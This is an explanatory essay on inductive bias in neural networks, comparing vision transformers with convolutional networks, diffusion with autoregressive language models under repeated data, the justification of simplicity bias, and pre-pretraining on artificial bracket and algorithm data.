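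| Images in the first stage of training | Base model (86 million weights) | Large model (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 |

With the smallest collection, the transformers did worse than convolutional networks called ResNets, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. With 303 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.5 for the best ResNet, in about a quarter of the training time. In a separate test on subsets of the largest collection, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million. Across a range of model sizes, transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute that ResNets needed to reach the same accuracy. Dosovitskiy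 and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

### Better training, better convolutions

Two months later, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) used a better training recipe to raise the same base model's accuracy from 77.9 to 83.1 per cent with only the 1.3 million ImageNet images. Training on the 303 million images had raised it to 84.2 per cent, so the recipe provided most of the same improvement. This model is DeiT, and a smaller version of it was the ordinary transformer in the comparison with ConViT.

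The recipe relied heavily on altered images. Two of its techniques combine pairs of photographs, by blending them or pasting part of one into the other, and mix their labels to match. Removing both lowered accuracy before the final fine-tuning from 81.8 to 75.8 per cent. Another technique puts several altered copies of the same photograph into each training batch, and removing it instead lowered accuracy to 76.5 per cent. These alterations also add inductive bias, since a person chose them believing they change the right answer in a known way.

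Touvron and colleagues also passed on a convolutional network's bias without building it in, by training a transformer to match a teacher network's predictions as well as the true labels. A transformer teacher with 81.8 per cent accuracy produced a student with 81.9 per cent, while a convolutional teacher with only 80.0 per cent produced a student with 82.7 per cent. The predictions of students trained by convolutional networks also matched those networks' predictions on individual images more often, so the students probably learned some of the networks' bias.

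Convolutional networks also had room for improvement. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, trained a standard ResNet with a recipe like DeiT's, which raised its accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent. They then borrowed other features of transformer design one at a time, such as wider layers and fewer normalisation steps, and reached 81.4 per cent. This was slightly better than a comparable Swin transformer, which limits attention to local windows. Enlarging the neighbourhood each filter covers from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 helped, but enlarging it further didn't. The network, ConvNeXt, kept both locality and weight sharing.

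Convolutions can do this well because locality restricts a whole network much less than it restricts one layer. On the 14-by-14 grid, information can travel between opposite corners in 13 layers with 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, or in five with 7-by-7 neighbourhoods.

Convolutional networks also held up with far more data. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists a convolutional network from the NFNet family that reached 89.2 per cent after training on the same 303 million images as the 2020 transformers. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images. This table compares their best one with published transformers, using their own estimates of training time on the same type of chip:

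| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Thousands of chip-core hours |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.4 | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2 | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3 | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45 | 280 |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers had trained on an earlier collection of 3 billion images and the NFNets were designed for this type of chip. On the previous generation of chips, the NFNet would have needed slightly more time than the first two transformers. But the comparison doesn't show the gap that the 2020 results suggested.

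### Where the image comparison stands

The two designs remain close. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, updated the plain vision transformer with techniques from recent language models. These are accuracies for networks trained only on ImageNet:

| Size | ConvNeXt (convolutional) | DeiT-III (transformer) | ViT-5 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82.1 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| Base | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
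| Large | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.9 |

The large ConvNeXt uses about half as much compute per image as the large transformers. The update also restores some spatial bias, because ViT-5's attention takes account of the distance and direction between two patches, as a convolution does. ViT-5 keeps the learned position labels too, because with relative positions alone the network could treat an image and a copy with its patches flipped as equivalent.

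The choice between transformers and convolutional networks matters more on some other tasks. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) reports that transformers consistently beat convolutional networks on a set of abstract grid puzzles. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) reports that transformers needed much longer training than convolutional networks to predict how easily fluid flows through a porous material.

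Recent vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL nevertheless use plain vision transformers. These offer little advantage in accuracy on photographs, so the reason may be convenience. Smith and colleagues point out that a transformer can use similar components for images and other kinds of data.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

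The vision transformer supports only part of the argument. Scale did matter more than design. Billions of additional images added 3.6 points to the 86.8 per cent that the best NFNet had reached without extra data, while convolutional networks and transformers with similar compute differed by at most 0.2 points. Smith and colleagues read their results as support for the lesson in this sense. But the convolutional networks kept improving up to the largest budget, so the case doesn't show that their built-in assumptions eventually held them back. The transformer's recovery on 1.3 million images also depended on human knowledge about which alterations a photograph can undergo.

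Convolution is also an awkward example of the kind of knowledge Sutton opposes. He counts convolutional networks among the successes because they replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. He argues against specifying by hand what an ear looks like, which is much more specific than assuming that ears look similar wherever they appear.

### Two ways to predict text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given "The cat sat on the mat", the model learns to predict "cat" from "The", then "sat" from "The cat", and so on. The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token.

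A masked diffusion model learns to fill gaps instead. For each training text, the procedure picks a random fraction between 0 and 1 and hides about that fraction of the tokens, which might leave "The ___ sat on ___ mat". The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write new text, it starts with only gaps and fills them in over several steps. A six-word text gives an autoregressive model six prediction tasks, while for a masked diffusion model there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which words to hide.

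The diffusion model is less constrained because it can predict text in any order, while an autoregressive model always predicts from left to right. The fixed order limits which predictions the network is trained to make, but it doesn't exclude any pattern of text, since the probability of a whole sentence can always be written as a product of left-to-right predictions. Locality in a convolution is different because it prevents a single layer from combining distant patches.

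### Many passes over little text

Autoregressive models train much more efficiently than diffusion models when they see each text once. Earlier studies found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute to match them. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when text is limited and training has to repeat it. They trained 100 models of each type, with up to 2.5 billion weights, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes.

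These are the average log losses per token on new text for models trained on 100 million tokens:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best result | 3.71 (50 passes) | 3.55 (500 passes) |

Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so after one pass the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. By the end, it assigned the correct token about 17 per cent more probability, on a geometric average, than the best autoregressive model did. The autoregressive models got worse with further training, while the diffusion models were still improving when the experiment stopped.

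To measure what repetition is worth, Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula from earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. If U is the number of unique tokens and E is the number of passes, training is worth as much as a single pass over

U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

fresh tokens. R measures how slowly repeated text loses its value. The fitted value was about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. For 100 million unique tokens, this gives:

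| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth to an autoregressive model | Worth to a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 billion | 0.39 billion | 0.40 billion |
| 50 | 5 billion | 2.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 500 | 50 billion | 3.2 billion | 31.5 billion |

The formula overestimates the performance of autoregressive models because it allows for repeated data to stop helping but not to hurt. In the experiment, too many passes over the data made these models worse.

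The compute at which a diffusion model catches up with an autoregressive one grew as U to the power 2.174, where U is the amount of unique training text, so doubling U multiplies that compute by about 4.5. On the fitted curve, the crossover comes at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million unique tokens and 1.6 × 10²¹ for 500 million. With more unique text, an autoregressive model can keep learning for longer before it has to train on the same text many times.

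Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same kind of crossover with larger datasets. They trained models with a billion weights on a total of 96 billion tokens, of which between 0.5 and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when there was little unique text. The crossover came later with more unique text, and above about 1.5 billion unique tokens it didn't come before training ended. It also came slightly later with higher-quality text. It came earlier with larger models, because large autoregressive models overfitted sooner.

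In their largest experiment, Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion weights, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding tests within about 1.5 × 10²² operations. The curve from Prabhudesai and colleagues would put the crossover near 10²⁴, but it may not apply to code or to test scores. The curve is also based on the best models at each compute budget, whereas Ni and colleagues compared two models of one fixed size.

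Diffusion models make good use of scarce text, but Ni and colleagues estimate that they need over 100 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach their full potential. Diffusion models also overfit eventually, and sooner if they are large or have little text.

### How much of the gain is regularisation?

Hiding random words makes a passage harder to memorise. A network trained many times on the same 20-word passage can memorise which word comes next. But there are about a million ways to hide some of those 20 words, so a diffusion model rarely trains on the passage in the same form twice. Hiding words is a form of regularisation, a general term for techniques, such as weight decay, that limit how closely a model fits its training data.

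Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, published in October 2025, tested whether this accounts for the advantage. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One model received text with random gaps, like a diffusion model, but still predicted the next token from left to right. Others were ordinary autoregressive models with stronger weight decay or with dropout. These are their average scores on six tests:

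| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8 |
| Autoregressive, with random gaps in the input | 48.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.1 |
| Autoregressive, with weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Autoregressive, with 10 per cent dropout | 51.3 |

The gaps alone account for about nine-tenths of diffusion's advantage over the plain autoregressive model, and ordinary regularisation did better than either.

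The usual weight decay for language models is 0.1, which suits training on text that never repeats. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained autoregressive models on repeated passes over 200 million tokens and found that larger models needed more weight decay. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights, 1.6 for one with 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for larger ones. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million at the usual value, but larger models always did better once weight decay was tuned. The same architecture on the same text therefore needed a much stronger bias toward small weights as its flexibility grew.

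Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, then repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both types. These are the losses for models with 257 million weights and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead appears with the usual weight decay but disappears with the stronger penalty. A diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the last row doesn't show that autoregressive models are better. The two kinds of model also performed about equally at two other model sizes. These results are strong evidence that most of the original gap came from under-regularising the autoregressive models.

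Two earlier findings seem to contradict this. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that neither hiding tokens nor dropping attention weights helped autoregressive models. Ni and colleagues found that hiding tokens and using dropout helped but didn't close the gap. However, both teams kept weight decay at 0.1, and the amount of noise also matters. Gao and colleagues found that hiding up to 10 per cent of the tokens didn't fully prevent overfitting, while raising the limit to 30 or 50 per cent did. Gao's models also had five unique tokens per weight, compared with one in Ni's tests of noise, so they were less prone to overfitting.

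Training a model to predict text in several orders may still help. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained autoregressive models on texts rearranged in up to 16 fixed orders, and with all 16 the loss came close to that of diffusion models. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined three alterations when training a small autoregressive model on 75 million unique tokens: replacing a few input tokens with random ones, reversing some of the texts, and sometimes predicting a token further ahead than the next one. The best loss fell from 4.015 to 3.805. Some alterations didn't help, such as predicting each of the next five tokens equally often, which made the training task too different from the test. Weight decay was only 0.033, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with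 stronger weight decay.

Xu and colleagues tested this for random gaps by training strongly regularised autoregressive models on both complete texts and texts with gaps. The loss fell by 0.006 for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that adding the gaps helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. So random gaps provide some useful bias that weight decay doesn't, but not enough to explain the original lead.

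### Why the two crossovers seemed to disagree

"Less constrained" describes what a model can do, or the order in which it can do it, but the strength of its bias also depends on its training. In 2020 the vision transformer had fewer constraints than a convolutional network and little in its training to compensate, so its overall bias was weaker. A diffusion language model has fewer constraints than an autoregressive one, but its training objective randomly masks parts of the text, so at the usual weight decay its overall bias against memorising is stronger. In both cases, the model with the stronger bias did better when trained on many repetitions of a small dataset. Strengthening the other model's regularisation removed most of its disadvantage.

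The image experiments varied the number of passes over the data as well as the number of photographs. The transformers made 300 passes over the 1.3 million images, but only 7 to 14 over the 303 million. The smallest dataset therefore tested how well they learned from heavily repeated data, much as the later experiments did with text.

When fresh text is plentiful, discouraging memorisation helps little, and the fixed order of an autoregressive model saves compute. An autoregressive model is trained to predict every token in a text, whereas a diffusion model predicts only the hidden tokens, half of them on average, and has to learn many more kinds of prediction. The image comparison shows no comparable saving from the constraint, since the less constrained model initially seemed to need less compute.

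A model can also train on both text objectives. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that with up to 16 passes over the data, using about 1/64 of the training for gap-filling did not worsen left-to-right prediction. With more repetition, the best mixtures used 8 to 32 left-to-right passes over each text and the remaining passes for gap-filling. More left-to-right passes led to overfitting, and fewer led to underfitting.

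The result is less clear for larger datasets. Xu and colleagues compared the two types under strong weight decay only with 100 million unique tokens. Ni and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both models they trained on 10 billion tokens, so tuning it may shrink diffusion's lead there too.

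## Is a preference for simple functions a correct bias?

Weight decay and dropout discourage a network from memorising its training data. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks without either, and without data augmentation, and the networks still classified new photographs well, though slightly less well than before. The networks could also fit random training labels almost perfectly. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this is a puzzle. A network that can fit random labels can represent a huge number of functions that match the training photographs but are useless on new ones, so no guarantee based on a small hypothesis space applies to it. Yet with real labels it finds one of the few functions that also work on new photographs. A popular explanation is that neural networks favour simple functions, but this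 preference helps only if the target function is simple in the same sense.

### Many settings of the weights, few functions

A network can have far more weights than training examples and still favour simple functions, because a simple function usually has far more settings of the weights that compute it than a complex one does. Take a single unit that judges oatmeal by whether it is hot and whether it is bright. It calculates

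a + b × hot + c × bright

where each feature is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and it labels the bowl tasty if the total is positive. Two features allow 16 rules. If one picks a, b and c at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the rules turn up this often:

| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one feature or none, such as "tasty if hot" | 6 | 10.8% |
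| Combines both, such as "tasty if hot and bright" | 8 | 4.4% |
| "Tasty if exactly one is true" and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

For "tasty if hot", b must be positive and larger than the sizes of a and c combined. For "tasty if hot and bright", all three weights need the right sign and none may be larger in size than the other two combined, so fewer settings qualify. A single unit can't compute the last two rules, and a larger network needs a more particular combination of weights to do so.

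Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), studied the same effect with seven features, which give 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and well over 10,000 weights, enough to represent any of them. They picked the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

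They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string of 0s and 1s, then estimating how short a compression method could make it. "Tasty if hot" might give 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses to a very short string, while the results of 128 coin flips hardly compress. The ideal measure would be the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, but no procedure can calculate that for every string.

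The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. The probability that random weights gave a particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel:

2ᴷ functions × a probability of 2⁻ᴷ each = about the same total at every K

An untrained network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If all functions were equally probable, those of maximum complexity would have about half of the total probability.

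A small change in the exponent breaks this cancellation. If each function's probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the total probability at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K), and a level of complexity 100 bits higher would be about 1,000 times as likely.

Training then eliminates the functions that don't fit. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of the inputs has a probability of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1 per cent, of fitting 64 random examples. Mingard and colleagues multiplied probabilities like this by the prior probability of each level of complexity. The result predicted fairly well how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be. This suggests that most of the bias was there before training, although gradient descent may add some.

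### What happens when the preference is weaker

To show that the preference for simplicity causes good generalisation, researchers have to change the preference and measure how generalisation changes. In the 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard and colleagues did this with networks whose units squash every number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve and varied its spread from 1 to 8. With a large spread, each layer exaggerates small differences between inputs, so after ten layers two similar inputs may get unrelated outputs. The preprint shows that in the limit of infinitely many layers and an infinite spread, all functions become equally probable. Such a network has no inductive bias, like the oatmeal learner that gives all 256 rules the same weight.

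They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted them perfectly, then tested it on the other 64. When the target was simple, the network with a spread of 1 had a much lower error than the one with a spread of 8. The first network typically learned a function simpler than the target, and the second learned a more complex one. As the target became more complex, the gap narrowed, until both networks did poorly. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

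The network with a spread of 8 was still about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by even more. The odds between two particular functions can therefore make a soft bias look stronger than it is. Its strength has to be judged against the number of functions it makes less likely.

Another experiment combined this soft bias with a hard one by discarding every function above a complexity limit. The error of the learner that picked at random rose steadily as the limit rose above the target's complexity. The limit made little difference to the network with a spread of 1, because that network rarely chose very complex functions anyway. This fits Wilson's argument that a good soft bias makes restrictions unnecessary.

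The pattern was similar for networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A larger spread or more layers raised the error, and the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank when the researchers randomized a quarter or half of the digits' labels. This evidence is less direct because they couldn't calculate the full prior for these networks. They also couldn't make the preference for simple functions much stronger than usual, so the results show that weakening it does harm, but not that its usual strength is best.

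Because of the no-free-lunch theorems, a network that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. The preprint gives parity as an example, where a bowl is tasty if an odd number of its features are present. Changing any single feature reverses the answer, so the bowls most similar to a given bowl all have the opposite label. A network that tends to treat similar bowls alike will probably predict the wrong labels. Yet a very short program can compute parity. A function that is simple in a programming language may therefore not be simple for a network, and vice versa.

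### Learning a better-suited bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a different bias does better. They changed the activation function, the calculation each unit applies to its total before passing it on. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and others had previously found that much of the preference for simple functions comes from ReLU.

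They described an activation function by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, and used a search to adjust the heights. Each round started with new random weights and a new split of the data. A network trained on one part of the data with the activation function fixed, and the search then changed the heights to lower the error on another part. This favoured functions that helped networks generalise from any starting point.

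To measure the complexity of the trained networks, they moved in small steps along a straight line between two training examples and added up the sizes of the changes in the output. If the outputs along the way are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the total is 3. If they are 0, 3, 0 and 3, it is 9. A high total usually means the output has a high frequency, rising and falling many times over a short distance.

On four standard small-image datasets, networks with learned activation functions classified images barely better than networks with ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it found a smooth version very similar to one already in wide use. When it started from zero, it found wave-shaped functions that performed about as well. So ReLU is close to a local optimum for these tasks, though it isn't the only good choice.

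They then used the same images but asked the network to output the class as a number, such as 8 for a picture of an 8. This is harder, because a 3 and an 8 look alike but need outputs that are 5 apart. Now the learned activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Since the images were the same, whether the bias was correct depended on what the network had to predict.

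The usual bias toward simple functions was also a poor match for many tables of data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Decision trees handle this well because they split each column at thresholds. On 16 datasets, ordinary networks were generally less accurate than trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. But on some of the datasets, simple functions were best and ReLU did quite well.

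The largest differences came from arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock. When adding modulo 27, for example, 26 + 1 is 0. ReLU networks often learn the training examples long before they can answer new ones, a delay that researchers call grokking. With a learned activation function, a network learned this task about ten times as fast. The function resembled a sine wave, which suits answers that repeat. These are the average accuracies over 22 arithmetic tasks:

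| Activation function | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 19.9% |
| Learned on a single task, then used on all 22 | 54.0% |
| Learned on all 22 tasks together | 61.5% |

The middle row is the best evidence that the new bias suits a whole family of tasks, because almost all of its score comes from tasks the search hadn't used.

Complexity doesn't explain all of these improvements. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so the search must also have changed the bias in other ways. The networks were also small and simple, and Teney and colleagues leave open how much the best current architectures would gain from better activation functions.

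### Different tests of the same image models

Even in image classification, how strong a preference for simplicity works best depends on the test. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, from September 2025, studied CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. It first criticises measuring a function's complexity by adding up changes in its output. Doubling all of a model's outputs doubles this total, even though the function rises and falls no more often.

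The study's own measure compares a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image, such as broad areas of light and dark, with its sensitivity to fine detail. To find each sensitivity, the study gradually blends one image into another at only that level of detail and records how much the model's scores change. The measure is the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. A higher ratio means a stronger preference for simplicity.

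The researchers strengthened this preference in a convolutional model by making its activation functions smoother. The new measure, a ratio, rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. In a vision transformer, where they rescaled some of the layers instead, the ratio ranged from 2.64 to 3.31. The ratio wasn't perfectly consistent, since in a larger convolutional model it rose, fell slightly and then rose again.

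After fine-tuning, models with a stronger preference for simplicity did better on photographs that differed from the training set and on images altered to fool a different model. Models with a weaker preference did better on images altered to fool the model being tested. These are correlations, and smoothing or rescaling a network may change more than its preference for simplicity. Still, someone who sets the strength of this preference by accuracy on ordinary photographs could easily choose the wrong strength for a model that will face deliberate attacks.

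### Shortcut learning

A preference for simplicity is most clearly harmful in shortcut learning, where a network learns the wrong feature because it is the simplest one that predicts the labels. Suppose every cow in a photo collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network may learn to tell the animals apart by the colour of the ground, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

More photographs of the same kind won't correct the mistake. If the rule about the ground takes 30 bits to describe and the rule about the animal's shape takes 50, a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ favours the ground by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. Cows on grass fit both rules, so they don't change these odds. A test set from the same collection won't reveal the problem either, because the rule about the ground classifies every picture correctly. As with Warstadt and colleagues' counterexamples, only exceptions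 such as a cow on sand can separate the two rules.

Teney and colleagues tested whether a different activation function could prevent shortcuts. Each of their training images combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. In each test image, only one half predicted the label. The ReLU network had learned to use only the digit, and it scored about 10 per cent, no better than chance, when it had to use the photograph. One learned activation function made the network rely more on the photographs, and another made it rely more on the digits.

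The shift was only partial. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. To find these activation functions, Teney and colleagues also needed a set of images in which only the chosen half was informative. Someone who has such images could add them to the training data as counterexamples. A new activation function is therefore most useful if it carries over to tasks that lack such images, which this experiment didn't test.

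### Does the preference need a justification for each domain?

People often defend a preference for simple functions by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the theorems usually cited for this principle are about something other than simplicity. Haussler's theorem, for example, concerns the size of a hypothesis space, so it gives the same guarantee for eight rules picked at random from the 256 oatmeal rules as for the eight one-feature rules, however complicated the random ones are. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) look simple because they have only one adjustable number, α. But by choosing α precisely enough, one can label arbitrarily many suitably placed points in any way, so the curves' Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is infinite.

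Explanations of neural networks instead rely on the simplicity of the individual function that a network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. Bounds like the one Wilson uses hold for any prior, so they favour whichever functions the learner considered probable in advance, simple or not. Simplicity also depends on the description language, since any given function has a short description in some language. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple functions is an assumption about the task, and that calling it Occam's razor makes it look better supported than it is.

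Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to support the assumption. One is that the world is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people make datasets simpler by the way they collect and label them. The most modest approach is to justify the bias one domain at a time, and here they cite Batterman and Woodward, who trace the success of networks on photographs to statistical regularities in real images. Sterkenburg and colleagues don't commit themselves to any of these. They show that the usual explanation is missing a step, but the bias could still be correct for most tasks that people care about.

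Ebtekar and colleagues believe that the preference for simple functions has a general justification, based on Solomonoff induction. This is a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs in which a program of L bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. By the ln(1/w) bound, the mixture's total log loss on any data exceeds that of any predictor with a 100-bit program by at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

Ebtekar and colleagues address the dependence of simplicity on the choice of language by letting programs look up everything the learner already knows. For someone who owns a copy of the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are a complete description of it. A predictor is therefore simple if the learner can specify it briefly using information they already have. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival predictor can do much better than this form of Solomonoff induction only if its code contains information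 about the data that the learner lacks. For example, the code could contain next week's lottery numbers, which nobody has yet.

This also separates the straight line from the contrived cubic in the wrap-around example, which counting hypotheses could not do. It is easy to write a program that settles on the line after the first observation, but singling out the cubic takes information equivalent to all three observations.

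The theorem makes no assumption about the domain, but it guarantees only that no method available to the learner can do much better than Solomonoff induction. If the data have no pattern that the learner could find, Solomonoff induction will fail, and so will the other methods.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises further objections. One is that no computer can carry out the method, and no computable method can replace it. For any computable predictor of a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence in which each digit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most a half. The predictor loses at least 0.69 on every digit, so its total loss grows without limit, yet a program that constructs the sequence in the same way predicts it perfectly. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is not a practical algorithm and treat it as an ideal that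 real systems may approximate.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes the method work. The guarantee holds because every program has some weight, and it would hold with many other weightings. This seems right, although the weights of infinitely many programs can total at most 1, so any such prior must give very small weights to all programs beyond some length. It can still rank all programs up to any chosen length in any order, even if that length is greater than that of any program a practical learner could run.

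Ebtekar and colleagues define simplicity relative to what a learner already knows, which narrows the dispute because much of that knowledge is about particular domains. Someone who knows that molecules behave the same after rotation can describe an equivariant network briefly. Their argument supports using such knowledge, but it doesn't justify the particular preference built into a ReLU network. Ordinary networks can do worse than chance on parity and learn addition modulo 27 slowly, even though both have very short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out much more general computations, but they leave open whether any network's bias favours short programs in general.

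## Can a useful bias be taught before the main training?

Changing a network's activation function can give it a more suitable bias. Training the network on something else first can do this without changing its design, because the main training then starts from better weights than random ones. Evolution can produce such weights over many generations, but a short period of training on artificial data may be enough.

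Starting weights matter because many settings of the weights usually fit the training data, and training tends to end at one close to where it began. Suppose a model adds two weights, a and b, and the sum has to be 4. Gradient descent changes both by the same amount at each step, because both have the same effect on the error. If it starts from 0 and 0, it ends at 2 and 2. If it starts from 3 and 0, it ends at 3.5 and 0.5. Both results fit the data, but they give different answers in a new case that uses only a. Earlier training that left the weights at 3 and 0 would therefore bias the model towards relying on a. The bias is soft, since one more training example that uses only a would determine both weights, wherever they started.

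### Brackets before English

Language models normally start with random weights and train directly on ordinary text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained them on strings of brackets, a stage that researchers call pre-pretraining. In one of these artificial languages, every bracket must close and the pairs must nest, as in ([{}]). In another, called shuffle Dyck, the pairs may also cross, as in ([{])}. To predict the next symbol, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Predicting English text requires similar tracking. In "the keys that the man by the doors lost are here", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words back.

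Hu and colleagues measure the value of this bias with the marginal rate of substitution, which is the number of steps of ordinary training data that each step on brackets saves. For example, a model might need 10,000 steps of web text to reach a certain loss, but only 6,000 if it first trains on brackets for 500 steps. Those 500 steps save 4,000 steps of web text, so the rate is 4,000/500 = 8, and training is 35 per cent shorter overall. At a rate of 1, brackets would be as useful as the same amount of web text. A negative rate means that the model needs more web text after training on brackets than it would have needed without them.

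These are the results for a model with 160 million weights, after 10,000 steps (about 665 million tokens) of web text:

| First-stage data | Example | Final loss on web text | Marginal rate of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.780 | |
| Nested brackets, one type | ((())) | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | ([{}]) | 3.743 | 3.6 |
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | ([{])} | 3.741 | 7.2 |
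| Strings that repeat themselves | 123123 | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| Random whole numbers | | 3.798 | −6.0 |
| More web text | | 3.754 | 6.7 |

Hu and colleagues predicted that a language would help if it has a hierarchical structure and transformers can learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. The crossing brackets meet both conditions and had the highest rate. The nested brackets with 64 types, which are harder for transformers, saved about as many steps but needed 1,000 steps of first-stage training instead of 500. The structure itself mattered, because imitation strings with the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples helped less than the real ones.

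A first stage of web text (last row) lowered the loss by 0.026, two-thirds of the 0.039 reduction from crossing brackets, and its rate was nearly as high. Much of the saving at this size therefore probably has little to do with brackets.

For a model with a billion weights trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text, the crossing brackets had a rate of about 17 and cut the total training tokens by 33 per cent. Hu and colleagues also checked whether the smaller model still used what it had learned from brackets. They identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on text, and then switched off the other half. The model did better this way than with a random half switched off.

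### Sorting lists and deriving conclusions

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates or merging two lists. About 2 million of these tokens, equal to 0.3 per cent of the web text in the main training, let a model reach the same loss with 55 per cent of that text. The figure was 67 per cent for computer code and, with 10 million artificial tokens, 86 per cent for mathematics problems.

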